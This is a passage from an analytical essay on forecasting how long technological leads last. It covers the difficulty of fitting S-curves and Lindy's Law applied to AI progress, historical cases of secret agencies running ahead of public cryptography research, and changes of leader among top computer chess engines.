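In practice, the analyst also has to estimate the exponential from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate hides most of the difference between it and a logistic curve. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the task as distinguishing two exponentials with nearly equal growth rates. When a logistic curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still nine-tenths of what it was originally.

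Simulations confirm that the ceiling can be estimated reliably only late in the curve. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated noisy data from a known S-curve and refitted the curve as each new point arrived. The fit was very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong in the nearly straight middle part, even with more than 40 points. It matched the true curve only when the data began to level off.

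Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the errors with about 35,000 fits to simulated data. Their tables relate the uncertainty of each parameter to the accuracy of the data and the portion of the curve they cover. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence (Modis later quoted 95%). But a technology grows fastest halfway up its curve, so someone who wants advance warning of the slowdown needs an estimate well before then.

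The error tables also assume that the true curve is logistic. In one of Sandberg and colleagues' examples, it is not: growth is perfectly exponential up to half the ceiling and only then begins to slow. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until they reach 0.5, so even infinitely many perfect measurements below that level could not distinguish them.

Such a curve is more realistic than it looks, because the cause of the eventual slowdown may not affect early growth. The LessWrong essay gives the example of a product whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If cautious buyers behave differently, sales to the enthusiasts can't be used to predict when the cautious majority will lose interest. Similarly, a shortage of electricity or suitable training data could have no visible effect on AI progress until it became severe.

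A forecaster can sometimes calculate a ceiling without fitting a curve to past data. In a simple epidemic model where people mix at random, the share of the population that must catch the disease before it begins to decline is 1 − 1/R0, where R0 is the number of people each patient infects at the start. That share is 50% if R0 is 2 and 80% if R0 is 5. To calculate a technology's ceiling in a similar way, a forecaster would need to know which resource or physical law will limit its performance.

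### Forecasts that bent too soon

Modis reports that logistic fits tend to place the ceiling too low, and that noise in the data makes this bias worse. To compensate, he runs several fits and keeps the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

Sandberg and colleagues found a related pattern when they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic. Until the true midpoint arrived, the fitted midpoint kept moving with the forecast date. An analyst who refitted the curve every week before then would have repeatedly predicted that growth was about to slow.

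Real forecasts have gone wrong in the same direction. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that expected COVID-19 to peak in late October, with 14.12 million total infections worldwide. By the time they wrote, in 2021, there had been at least ten times as many cases. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American output did peak in 1970 and then declined for decades, but hydraulic fracturing later lifted it above the old record. World output has kept rising past one predicted peak after another, although the amount of oil in the ground is finite.

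Solar power is the best-known case in energy forecasting of a plateau predicted too early. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares actual solar deployment with the projections in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. The projections repeatedly showed annual additions levelling off almost immediately, but additions kept growing. The agency presents its projections as scenarios that depend on stated policies, not as predictions, which excuses some of the error. But policy surprises alone can't easily explain why the errors were repeatedly in the same direction. The world's demand for energy does set an upper limit on solar adoption, but that limit was too far away to affect growth in those years.

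The same essay also cites the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline slowing before it did, and a sigmoid that researchers fitted to METR's time horizons in early 2026. The author chose these examples because they failed, so they do not show how often S-curve forecasts succeed. People who extended the airspeed trend beyond 1965 made the opposite error.

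Forecasts from trends without a ceiling also become uncertain quickly. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030.

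### A default for trends that nobody understands

In May 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten proposed that people who cannot model the causes of AI progress should fall back on Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of rapid AI progress from 2019, so the default expectation in 2026 was that it would continue for another seven years.

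The reasoning relies on the idea that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. Let u be the fraction of its life that has already passed, and suppose that u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A trend that is now seven years old will last seven years divided by u in total. It will survive at least x more years if u is below 7/(7 + x), and the probability of this is

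P(at least x more years) = 7/(7 + x)

The probability is one half for x = 7, so the median remaining time is seven years. The average is infinite, because the formula gives so much weight to extremely long trends. For x = 2 the probability is 7/9, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Alexander obtained this figure by assuming a Pareto distribution, in which very long durations are fairly common.

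The middle 90% of the distribution around that median runs from about four months to 133 years. In 1965, the trend in the airspeed record had lasted 52 years, since 1913, so the rule would have given even odds that it would continue until 2017. The trend stopped almost at once. A single case cannot refute a probability, but this one shows how risky it is to plan around the median.

A more serious objection is that nothing in the evidence on AI supports this particular distribution. Alexander admits he does not know what the assumption would mean for AI. Under other Pareto distributions, the chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/9 raised to some power. With a power of 2, the chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22% to 40%. With a power of one half, that chance falls to 12%. The essay does not offer a large collection of past technological trends, with their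 starting and ending dates, that could show which power fits best.

The assumption that 2026 is a random moment in the trend is also doubtful. People argue about how long a trend will last when it is producing dramatic results, and on a logistic curve absolute progress is fastest near the midpoint.

The answer also depends on the starting date. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gives a 12.5% chance of an end within two years. The chance rises to 50% for someone who believes that AI progress entered a new phase in 2024 and counts from then.

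Alexander intends Lindy's Law only for people who treat AI as a black box, and he asks anyone who predicts that the trend will end sooner than it implies to present a model of what will end it. That request is reasonable, and it applies equally to anyone who claims that leads in AI will soon shrink because the technology is about to level off. Lindy's Law can't settle that claim either way, because it estimates only how long a trend will last, not how high the ceiling is or whether another technology will follow.

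## Cryptography: how long secret agencies stayed ahead of public research

Cryptography is a good test of how long a lead can last when the leader has secrecy, money and staff. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart GCHQ employed mathematicians to make and break codes for decades before universities took up the subject. They could read whatever outsiders published, and they published almost nothing themselves. Some of their secret discoveries were later revealed along with their dates, so for a few techniques we can measure the lead as the years between the secret discovery and the public one. The results ranged from no measurable lead to about sixteen years.

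### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In traditional cryptography, two people who want to exchange coded messages first need a safe way to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this problem. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second, private key to decrypt it.

The best-known method is RSA, named after Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. In a toy version, the receiver multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes the product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the original number, 4, as the remainder. Finding the private exponent requires the two primes. Anyone can factor 33, but no publicly known method can factor a product of two suitably chosen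 primes of several hundred digits on today's computers.

James Ellis of GCHQ proved in a classified paper of January 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible, although his own scheme was impractical. According to *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999), Clifford Cocks, who had just finished a mathematics degree, wrote down essentially the RSA method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a way in 1974 for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Each person chooses a secret number, sends the other the result of a calculation with it, and combines the result they receive with their own secret number. Both arrive at the same key, and an eavesdropper cannot feasibly work it out.

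Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography and the key-agreement method in 1976, and RSA appeared within the next two years. GCHQ had the general idea almost seven years earlier, RSA four or five years earlier and key agreement about two years earlier.

These dates come from GCHQ, which revealed the work only in 1997. Campbell reports that historians complained because the agency released retyped papers rather than originals, although Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim. In 2016 GCHQ's director released two of Ellis's 1970 papers, as The Aperiodical reported in *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. Scans of the early papers closely match the retyped versions. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, made a similar claim for the NSA, but still no documents support it.

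GCHQ did very little with its lead. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier suggests that the agency did not see its discovery as a solution to the problem of distributing keys, because armies pass keys down a chain of command and soldiers rarely need to write securely to strangers. GCHQ also did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. According to Campbell, a leading American designer of equipment for verifying arms-control treaties first learned of signatures from *Scientific American*. By 1986 the United States had put RSA into monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site.

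Secrecy also made it harder for GCHQ to judge what it had found. Williamson wrote in a later paper that he had come to doubt the whole theory, because he could not prove the method secure and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. He could ask only colleagues with clearance, whereas an academic could have asked any specialist.

### Differential cryptanalysis and the design of DES

The longest documented lead was in a method of breaking ciphers. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages its cash machines sent to a central computer. The resulting cipher became a US government standard in 1977, called the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds with a 56-bit key. Each round mixes in some key bits, then replaces small groups of bits using lookup tables called S-boxes.

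In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. DES adds the same key bits to both, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here a and b are corresponding parts of the two messages, k is the key, and ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The attacker still does not know what the S-boxes will do to the difference, but some outcomes are more likely than others. For one S-box, a certain input difference produces a particular output difference in 8 of the 32 possible input pairs, whereas an even spread would give 2. By following the most likely differences through the rounds, the attacker can predict the likely difference between the two encrypted messages. Pairs that match the prediction reveal information about the key.

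In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) revealed that his team at IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and built DES to withstand it. The team made sure that no difference between two inputs to an S-box led to the same output difference more than a quarter of the time, and arranged the connections so that every pattern of differences had to pass through many S-boxes. If a pattern involves 20 S-boxes that behave independently, its probability is at most (1/4)^20, or less than one in a trillion.

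Public researchers worked out differential cryptanalysis in stages. In 1988 the Dutch cryptographer Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against FEAL, a Japanese cipher with only four rounds. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Shortly afterwards, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their later attack on the full cipher needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible in practice.

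The public was therefore at least 16 years behind. Coppersmith explains that IBM kept quiet after talks with the NSA, because the technique worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have weakened an American advantage over other countries. During those years, outsiders unknowingly designed ciphers that the technique could break.

It is less clear whose lead this was, because Coppersmith does not say whether the NSA already knew the technique when IBM found it. In a mailing-list reply titled *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, Farquhar (2008) repeated an Australian intelligence officer's claim that an American cryptographer had publicly said the NSA knew the technique from about 1965. That would make the lead 25 years, but Farquhar searched for the cryptographer's statement and could not find it.

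### Hash functions and the Flame malware

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures usually cover only the fingerprint. An attacker who finds a collision (two files with the same fingerprint) can therefore get a harmless file signed and transfer the signature to a harmful one.

In 1993 the American standards institute NIST issued the Secure Hash Algorithm, an NSA design now called SHA-0, which produces 160-bit fingerprints. Two years later NIST changed it into SHA-1 by adding a one-bit rotation to the step that expands the message. NIST said the change corrected a technical weakness but did not say what the weakness was.

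Public researchers published an explanation for the NSA's correction in 1998. Finding a SHA-0 collision by trying random messages would take about 2^80 attempts. *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, by Chabaud and Joux, described a method that needed about 2^61, roughly half a million times fewer. The method gave no advantage against SHA-1, which Chabaud and Joux took as strong evidence that the correction had made the algorithm safer. The Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang had independently found the same weakness in 1997. Public research therefore trailed the NSA's correction by two or three years. The NSA presumably did not know of the flaw when it designed SHA-0, so its lead can hardly have been longer than about five years.

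The 1998 attack adapted differential cryptanalysis to hash functions. Public researchers had discovered that technique late, but it then helped them find the next weakness much sooner. Chabaud and Joux worked at a French military research centre, so "public" here means open to everyone, not necessarily from a university.

The most recent secret attack that outsiders have been able to analyze comes from Flame, espionage malware that security researchers discovered in the Middle East in May 2012. It posed as a Windows update by using a collision in MD5, an older hash function. Wang and colleagues had publicly broken MD5 in 2004. In 2007 Marc Stevens and two colleagues published a more dangerous attack, the chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and computes endings that give both the same hash. Code for this attack was public by June 2009.

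Flame's makers carried out their collision attack in February 2010. Stevens examined it in 2012 and found a variant that nobody had published, and his institute, CWI in Amsterdam, announced that the design had required world-class cryptanalysis. Fillinger and Stevens (2015) reconstructed much of the method in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* and found no sign of superior techniques. They estimated that it required about 2^49.3 basic MD5 operations, roughly 27 times as many as the 2^44.55 required by the published attack.

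Flame's makers might have hidden a better method, but Fillinger and Stevens saw little reason for them to do so. It was not publicly known at the time that analysts could reconstruct an attack from a single forged certificate, and makers worried about revealing secrets could have used the public code. They may have built their own version before that code appeared. Malware experts were nearly certain that a state was responsible, and unnamed officials told the *Washington Post* that Flame was a joint American and Israeli operation. If so, two of the world's best-equipped intelligence services used a method worse than the publicly available one.

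### A newer case from post-quantum cryptography

A large quantum computer would break RSA and Diffie-Hellman. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when such a machine is built, so cryptographers are replacing these methods before one exists. Many of the replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding certain points in a lattice is very hard without a secret description of the lattice.

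GCHQ also designed a lattice scheme, called Soliloquy, in 2007. According to The Register (2014), the agency found a reasonably efficient quantum attack on it between 2010 and 2013 and dropped the project. It published the attack in October 2014. In a 2015 discussion with Bernstein, a fellow academic cryptographer, Chris Peikert noted that the attack also worked against two public proposals, from 2010 and 2013. So by the time it published, GCHQ had known for one to four years how to break schemes that outsiders were still developing.

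Public researchers were close behind. *A subfield-logarithm attack against ideal lattices* (2014), on the cr.yp.to blog, proposed another attack on lattices of this general kind eight months before GCHQ's paper. Bernstein (2022) accused GCHQ of suppressing its result until outsiders had all but one of the pieces, and added that those outsiders could easily have missed the last piece for many years. Because GCHQ ended its own lead by publishing, nobody can know how long it would otherwise have lasted. After the paper appeared, two academic teams spent about a year working out which other lattice schemes were vulnerable, as Quanta Magazine (2015) reported.

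NIST has since chosen a set of post-quantum algorithms through an open competition. Most of them rely on a lattice problem called Learning With Errors, as Smart notes in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*. In April 2024 Yilei Chen published what seemed to be an efficient quantum attack on some versions of that problem. Within about a week, other researchers found an error that he could not repair. In the 1970s, Williamson had no outside researchers to help him with his doubts. Open review still does not rule out a secret attack on the new standards.

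### The lags side by side

| Technique | Secret discovery | Public discovery | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Almost 7 years |
| RSA | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977–78 | 4–5 years |
| Key agreement over an open line | GCHQ, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, Biham and Shamir, 1990 | At least 16 years |
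| Weakness in SHA-0 | NSA, by 1995 | Wang, 1997; Chabaud and Joux, 1998 | 2–3 years, perhaps up to 5 |
| Chosen-prefix collisions in MD5 | Flame's makers, by February 2010 | Stevens and colleagues, 2007 | No lead visible |
| Quantum attack on Soliloquy | GCHQ, 2010–13 | GCHQ's own paper, October 2014 | 1–4 years, ended by publication |

Most of the apparent decline in the agencies' lead since 1990 depends on a single technique, differential cryptanalysis. Without it, the lags before 1990 run from two to seven years, and the later ones from zero to about five.

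### How large insiders and outsiders thought the lead was

At the RSA security conference in 2010, Brian Snow, a retired technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, said that the agency was still ahead by "a small handful of years, on average" (Waters, 2010, *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA*). He joked that the NSA "cheats" because it reads what academics publish and does not publish its own work. According to *Network World*, as cited by Pickens in *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*, Snow also said that the gap between the NSA and commercial technology had been huge in the 1980s, but that the two were now very close and moving slowly in "a mature field".

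Shamir, who was on the same panel, thought even this gave the NSA too much credit. He had looked through the titles of papers in its declassified journals and found nothing on public-key cryptography. Snow replied that people who invent things in parallel do not always use the same words. That was true of GCHQ, which called its version "non-secret encryption", but it is not evidence that the NSA had the idea.

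Schneier, an outsider, had come to a similar view. In *The Legacy of DES*, from 2004, he estimated that the NSA had been two decades ahead of public research in the 1970s and was perhaps a couple of years ahead by then.

A commenter on an online forum wrote that the NSA is generally believed to be about 30 years ahead of public research. The commenter cited the long delay before outsiders understood the design of DES, the early work on public-key cryptography, and a random-number generator based on elliptic curves that the NSA had promoted despite its flaws.

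Another commenter offered to bet against this at odds of 15 to 1. He thought a broad lead of three years was plausible, and perhaps ten years in a narrow area that few others worked on. He argued that the flaw in the random-number generator did not show superior mathematics, because outsiders had spotted it almost immediately. He also said that IBM, not the NSA, had developed differential cryptanalysis, so the agency had no lead over IBM. Even if all three examples held up, he said, they would imply a lead of about five years.

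No documented case comes near 30 years, and even the unconfirmed date of 1965 for differential cryptanalysis gives only 25. But five years is too low an upper limit, because the public lacked that technique for at least 16 years, whoever discovered it. The sceptic's distinction between broad and narrow leads fits the record better than either number. While outsiders knew nothing of differential cryptanalysis, they were developing uses for public-key cryptography that GCHQ had missed.

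### Did the field level off, or did the followers speed up?

Levelling off alone cannot explain Snow's account, although his phrase about a mature field suggests a logistic curve in which the agencies approached a ceiling and the public caught up. Levelling off narrows the gap in capability but does not shorten the follower's delay. In Snow's account the lead shrank to a handful of years, which means that public researchers moved through the same stages faster than the agencies had.

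There is good evidence that public research in cryptography grew after the early 1970s. Schneier recalls that at that time cryptography had no professors or conferences, and that the NSA did all the cryptographic research in the United States (IBM's team is an exception). Hellman's colleagues told him he was wasting his time, because the NSA must already have found anything he could discover. When the government asked for an encryption standard, it received one serious proposal, from IBM. When NIST sought a successor in 1997, it received 15 proposals from ten countries and chose a Belgian one.

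DES itself helped bring this about. The first academic cryptographers began their careers by trying to break it or to understand the NSA's changes, so the agency had given public researchers something to learn from. The unexplained parts of the design probably attracted more attention than a full explanation would have.

Outsiders' interests mattered as well as their numbers. Outsiders rediscovered public-key cryptography in only two to seven years, at a time when very few of them worked on the subject. Diffie and Hellman were interested in communication between strangers, which mattered far more to business than to armies. A lead may last where outsiders have no reason to work on a problem or are not allowed to. Diffie pointed out at the 2010 panel that academics cannot study many research problems in signals intelligence, because intercepting other people's communications is illegal. In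 *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, Blaze (2008) suspected that the NSA kept a large advantage in tasks that few civilians study, such as decoding unknown radio signals.

Ciphers in which both sides share a secret key do have something like a ceiling, as Schneier explained in *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* in September 2013, shortly after Edward Snowden leaked the agency's files. Modern ciphers of this kind have keys of at least 128 bits, and he put the practical limit for trying every key somewhere below 80 bits. A secret shortcut would therefore have to save at least 48 bits of work, a factor of about 280 trillion, to be practical. The best attack on DES saved 17 bits and needed 70 terabytes of known text. The NSA may well know attacks on such ciphers that academics do not, but Schneier considered it close to fanciful that they would work on real traffic.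 The agency and academics can both build ciphers that nobody can break in practice, so an advantage in theory makes little difference to users.

He saw no comparable limit for attacks on public-key methods, where no theory restricts how powerful new mathematical tricks might be. Public research as a whole did not look exhausted either. After decades of work on codes, researchers broke MD5 in 2004, published a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005 and opened up the field of lattice schemes. The growth of public research therefore explains the narrowing of the agencies' lead better than a ceiling on progress does, except perhaps for shared-key ciphers.

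The agencies' spending seems to have given them a shorter lead than one might expect. The budget that Snowden leaked gave the American code-making and code-breaking programme about 35,000 staff and $11 billion a year, including $440 million for research and technology. Schneier guessed that the research figure was more than everyone else in the world spent on cryptographic research. Even so, he and Snow both estimated that the agencies were years ahead rather than decades.

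### The leads that nobody can measure

The lags in the table above all come from secrets that eventually came out. In a review of his work that stayed classified until 1997, Ellis wrote that agencies normally release a secret only once they are sure that keeping it brings no further benefit. Any such table will therefore omit techniques that still work and that no outsider has found.

This selection makes recent leads look shorter than older ones even if their true length hasn't changed. Suppose every secret discovery stays ahead of the public for 25 years. By 2026 an outside observer would know about a discovery from 1974, which became public in 1999, but not about one from 2005, which will stay hidden until 2030. Even without this assumption, no lead that began in 2015 can be measured as longer than 11 years by 2026. The short lags since 1990 are therefore weaker evidence of shrinking leads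 than they appear.

The cases are also unrepresentative because DES, SHA-1 and Flame all put secret knowledge into something outsiders could analyze, whereas an agency that only eavesdrops leaves them nothing similar to analyze.

Some of the bias instead exaggerates the agencies' lead. Agencies have an interest in claiming to have been first, as with Inman's unsupported statement about public-key cryptography, and no reason to announce that they learned something from an academic journal. Schneier believed in 2004 that public researchers had just found weaknesses in SHA-1 that the NSA did not know about, but only the NSA could confirm this.

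Testimony from insiders partly avoids the selection problem, because insiders know about secrets that remain hidden. Snow was an insider, but he was speaking in public about his former employer. An internal NSA paper from 1989 may be more reliable, because it was written for colleagues. Blaze found it among documents that the agency had released in part. It presents an imaginary debate between an official who wants to share cryptographic technology with other countries and one who does not. Both accept that public expertise is growing fast. As Blaze reads it, even the opponent of sharing expects the NSA's mathematical advantage to shrink, and relies instead on the rest of the world being slow to use good cryptography.

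## Computer chess: steady gains and changing leaders

Chess programs, usually called engines, compete in public, so their leads are much easier to measure than those of secret agencies. Volunteers have run millions of games between engines and published dated ratings. The best engines improved steadily for more than thirty years, but the lead changed several times.

### What an Elo rating measures

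An Elo rating is a number that predicts results. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For a rating difference of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the higher-rated player's expected score, E, is 1/1.56, or 64%. A difference of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%.

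In chess, a player's expected score is a logistic function of the difference in rating between the two players, not of time. Like a benchmark score, it has to flatten near 100%, and it does not predict how ratings will change over the years.

The two kinds of curve are easy to confuse. Suppose engines gain 50 Elo points a year and each new one plays a match against the same grandmaster, whose strength never changes. The engines' expected score follows a logistic curve, rising from 10% to 90% in about 15 years and then levelling off. Someone who looked only at these matches would think progress had stopped, although the engines would still be gaining 50 points a year.

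Solving the formula for D gives

D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

This turns a match result into a rating difference. A score of 59–41, for instance, corresponds to 63 points.

### Three decades of nearly linear gains

The best chess programs' Elo rating rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially and algorithms improved at a similar pace. The computer scientist Ed Felten described this trend on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre.

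AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found the same pattern in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's yearly lists from 1984 to 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equalled about four years of normal progress. Katja Grace had examined it in her 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. A new version of the Rybka engine had entered the list just as the association moved some programs to a faster computer. The average program on the list gained 120 points at that time, and the jump was smaller by roughly that amount on lists whose hardware had not changed. Faster hardware therefore accounted for part of what looked like a breakthrough by one developer.

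Chess programs also progressed slowly through the range of human skill. Grace (2015) estimated in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* that they took about four decades to get from beginner level to beating world champion Garry Kasparov, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997.

Because growth is nearly linear, a gap in points converts easily into time. If the best engine gains 50 points a year, a 50-point gap is a one-year lead.

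### What a doubling of computing power is worth

The long-run trend reflects both faster computers and better programs. To separate the two, experimenters have a program play against a copy of itself that searches less.

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson played copies of his chess machine Belle against each other, each searching to a different depth. A copy that looked three moves ahead scored 4 out of 20 against one that looked four ahead, a difference of about 240 rating points. The four-move copy scored 5.5 out of 20 against one that looked five ahead, a difference of about 170 points. Thompson put the gain at around 100 points for each doubling of speed but found that it shrank once ratings passed 2000, a level that today's best engines far exceed.

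Later experiments also found shrinking gains. In a 2013 test of the engine Houdini 3, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points. Doubling it from 64,000 to 128,000 added 156, and from about 2 million to 4 million, 79. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* describes more than 110,000 games in which the gain per doubling shrank almost to zero, although only a few hundred of them used the deepest searches. Grace put the gain from doubling hardware at 30 to 60 points. In the forum post *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass puts it at about 70 points in the past and almost nothing for top engines today.

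These numbers determine how large a lead hardware can buy. If a doubling is worth g points, an engine with R times its rival's computing power leads by

D = g × log2(R)

With g = 50, ten times the computing power gives a lead of 166 points and an expected score of 72%. With g = 5, the lead is only 17 points. As long as g stays the same, the lead depends only on the ratio of the two sides' computing power, so a follower that always has a tenth of the leader's computing power stays equally far behind, however fast both computers become.

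### Hex and the limit of perfect play

The clearest example of a ceiling comes from Hex, a simpler board game that cannot end in a draw. Two players fill hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) trained programs by self-play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 cells, with different amounts of computing power.

As computing power increased, playing strength barely changed at first, then rose linearly with the logarithm of computing power until it reached perfect play. During the rise, ten times the computing power added about 500 Elo points, and a program needed roughly twice its opponent's computing power to win two-thirds of the games. Making the board one cell wider raised the computing power needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

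On the rising part of the curve, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would win about one game in twenty. Once both programs have enough computing power to play perfectly, they are equal, even if the leader still has ten times as much. Perfect play takes about fifty times as much computing power on a board two cells wider, so the same two developers could be equal on a small board and far apart on a larger one.

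Chess must have a ceiling too, because the number of possible positions is finite. But nobody has worked out perfect play from the starting position, so nobody knows how many points remain to be gained.

### How draws compress the differences

Strong chess engines draw most of their games against each other. On the rating list for fast games from CCRL (2026), a volunteer group, draws make up about 75% to 90% of games among the top engines, compared with 20% to 30% among engines rated near 2500.

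A draw gives each side half a point, so frequent draws pull every score towards 50%. If a share d of games end in draws, the better engine can score at most 1 − d/2. With 80% draws, an engine that never loses scores 60%, which corresponds to a lead of only 70 Elo points. With 90% draws, its maximum lead is 35 points.

Draws can greatly reduce the measured Elo gap between two engines, as a 2018 match shows. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a final between the two best engines, usually over 100 games. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the finals that the engine Stockfish has won. In the Season 11 final, Stockfish beat Houdini by 20 wins to 2, with 78 draws. The score of 59–41 corresponds to a lead of 63 Elo points. Counting only the decisive games, ten wins for every loss would correspond to a lead of 400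 points.

To get more decisive games, organizers start them from openings that favour one side, and each engine plays both sides. The African Chess Confederation explains that if an opening is too unbalanced, whichever engine has the better side wins. In the finals that Stockfish won, draws fell from 78 out of 100 in early 2018 to 36 in 2026, probably in large part because of the choice of openings. The measured lead in top-level chess therefore depends partly on which openings the organizers choose.

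Draws also affect the experiments on computing power. If two copies of an engine almost never lose, they will score close to 50% against each other even if the one with more time finds better moves. The flattening of match results in ordinary chess therefore doesn't show that the engines have nothing left to improve.

### Twenty years of leaders

The periods in the table are approximate because rating lists and championships sometimes had different engines in first place. Scores are from TCEC finals unless stated otherwise.

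| Engine | Time at the top | Margin | How rivals caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka | Late 2005 to 2010 | About 100 Elo points in 2008, on rating lists | Reverse engineering and published code |
| Houdini | 2010 to 2013, and another title in 2017 | 25–23 over Stockfish in 2013 | Better testing by competitors |
| Komodo | 2013 to 2016, alternating with Stockfish | 25–23, 33.5–30.5 and 53.5–46.5 over Stockfish | Open development of Stockfish |
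| AlphaZero | December 2017 to about 2019 | 64–36 over Stockfish, in a private match | A published method that volunteers rebuilt |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2019 to mid-2020, alternating with Stockfish | 106–94 over Stockfish in 2020, on Chess.com | Further work on Stockfish |
| Stockfish | Mid-2020 to 2026 | Between 52–48 and 59.5–40.5 | No rival has yet taken the title |

Rybka was a commercial program, and its author, Vasik Rajlich, kept the source code secret. But anyone who bought a copy could study the machine instructions and work out what they did. In 2007 an engine called Strelka appeared, which Rajlich said was a reverse-engineered early Rybka. Two years later, anonymous programmers published the source code of another engine, IPPOLIT, which he said came from Rybka 3. Robert Houdart drew on ideas from open-source engines like IPPOLIT for his own engine, Houdini, which overtook Rybka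 within about a year.

Rybka's own rise may have depended on someone else's work. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association stripped it of its world titles after concluding that Rajlich had copied from Fruit, an engine with public source code. Rajlich denied this.

No engine stayed ahead for long over the next few years. Komodo won Seasons 5, 7 and 8, Stockfish won Seasons 6 and 9, and Houdini won Season 10. Meanwhile, Stockfish's developers had begun using volunteers' computers to test each proposed change over thousands of games, which let them find improvements worth only a few points. Komodo's successor fell out of the top division in 2025, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday*.

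AlphaZero, from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and judged positions with a large neural network, whereas earlier engines used rules that people had written. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws. That is a lead of 100 Elo points, but critics objected that the programs ran on very different hardware and that the time limits did not suit Stockfish.

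DeepMind published the method but did not release the program. Volunteers used the description to build Leela Chess Zero, which won its first TCEC title in 2019, about a year and a half after the announcement. In January 2020, the Stockfish team reported that version 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. Gains between versions of one engine do not carry over exactly to a different opponent, but Stockfish had probably made up its deficit in about two years, without a neural network.

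Leela's lead was small. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* reports that 174 of the 200 games were draws. The score corresponds to a difference of about 21 Elo points. Stockfish won their next TCEC final, in July 2020, by 53.5–46.5.

A month later, the Stockfish developers added a neural network of their own. It runs quickly on an ordinary processor because it is small and, after each move, recalculates only the parts that the move affects. The idea for this kind of network came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The Stockfish developers kept their existing search, which looks at far more positions than Leela's. In version 16.1 they removed the last handwritten rules for judging positions.

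### Stockfish in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Stockfish won its twelfth TCEC title in a row, beating a newcomer called Reckless 59–41, a margin of 63 Elo points. Its winning margins over the six-year streak ranged from 14 to 67 points.

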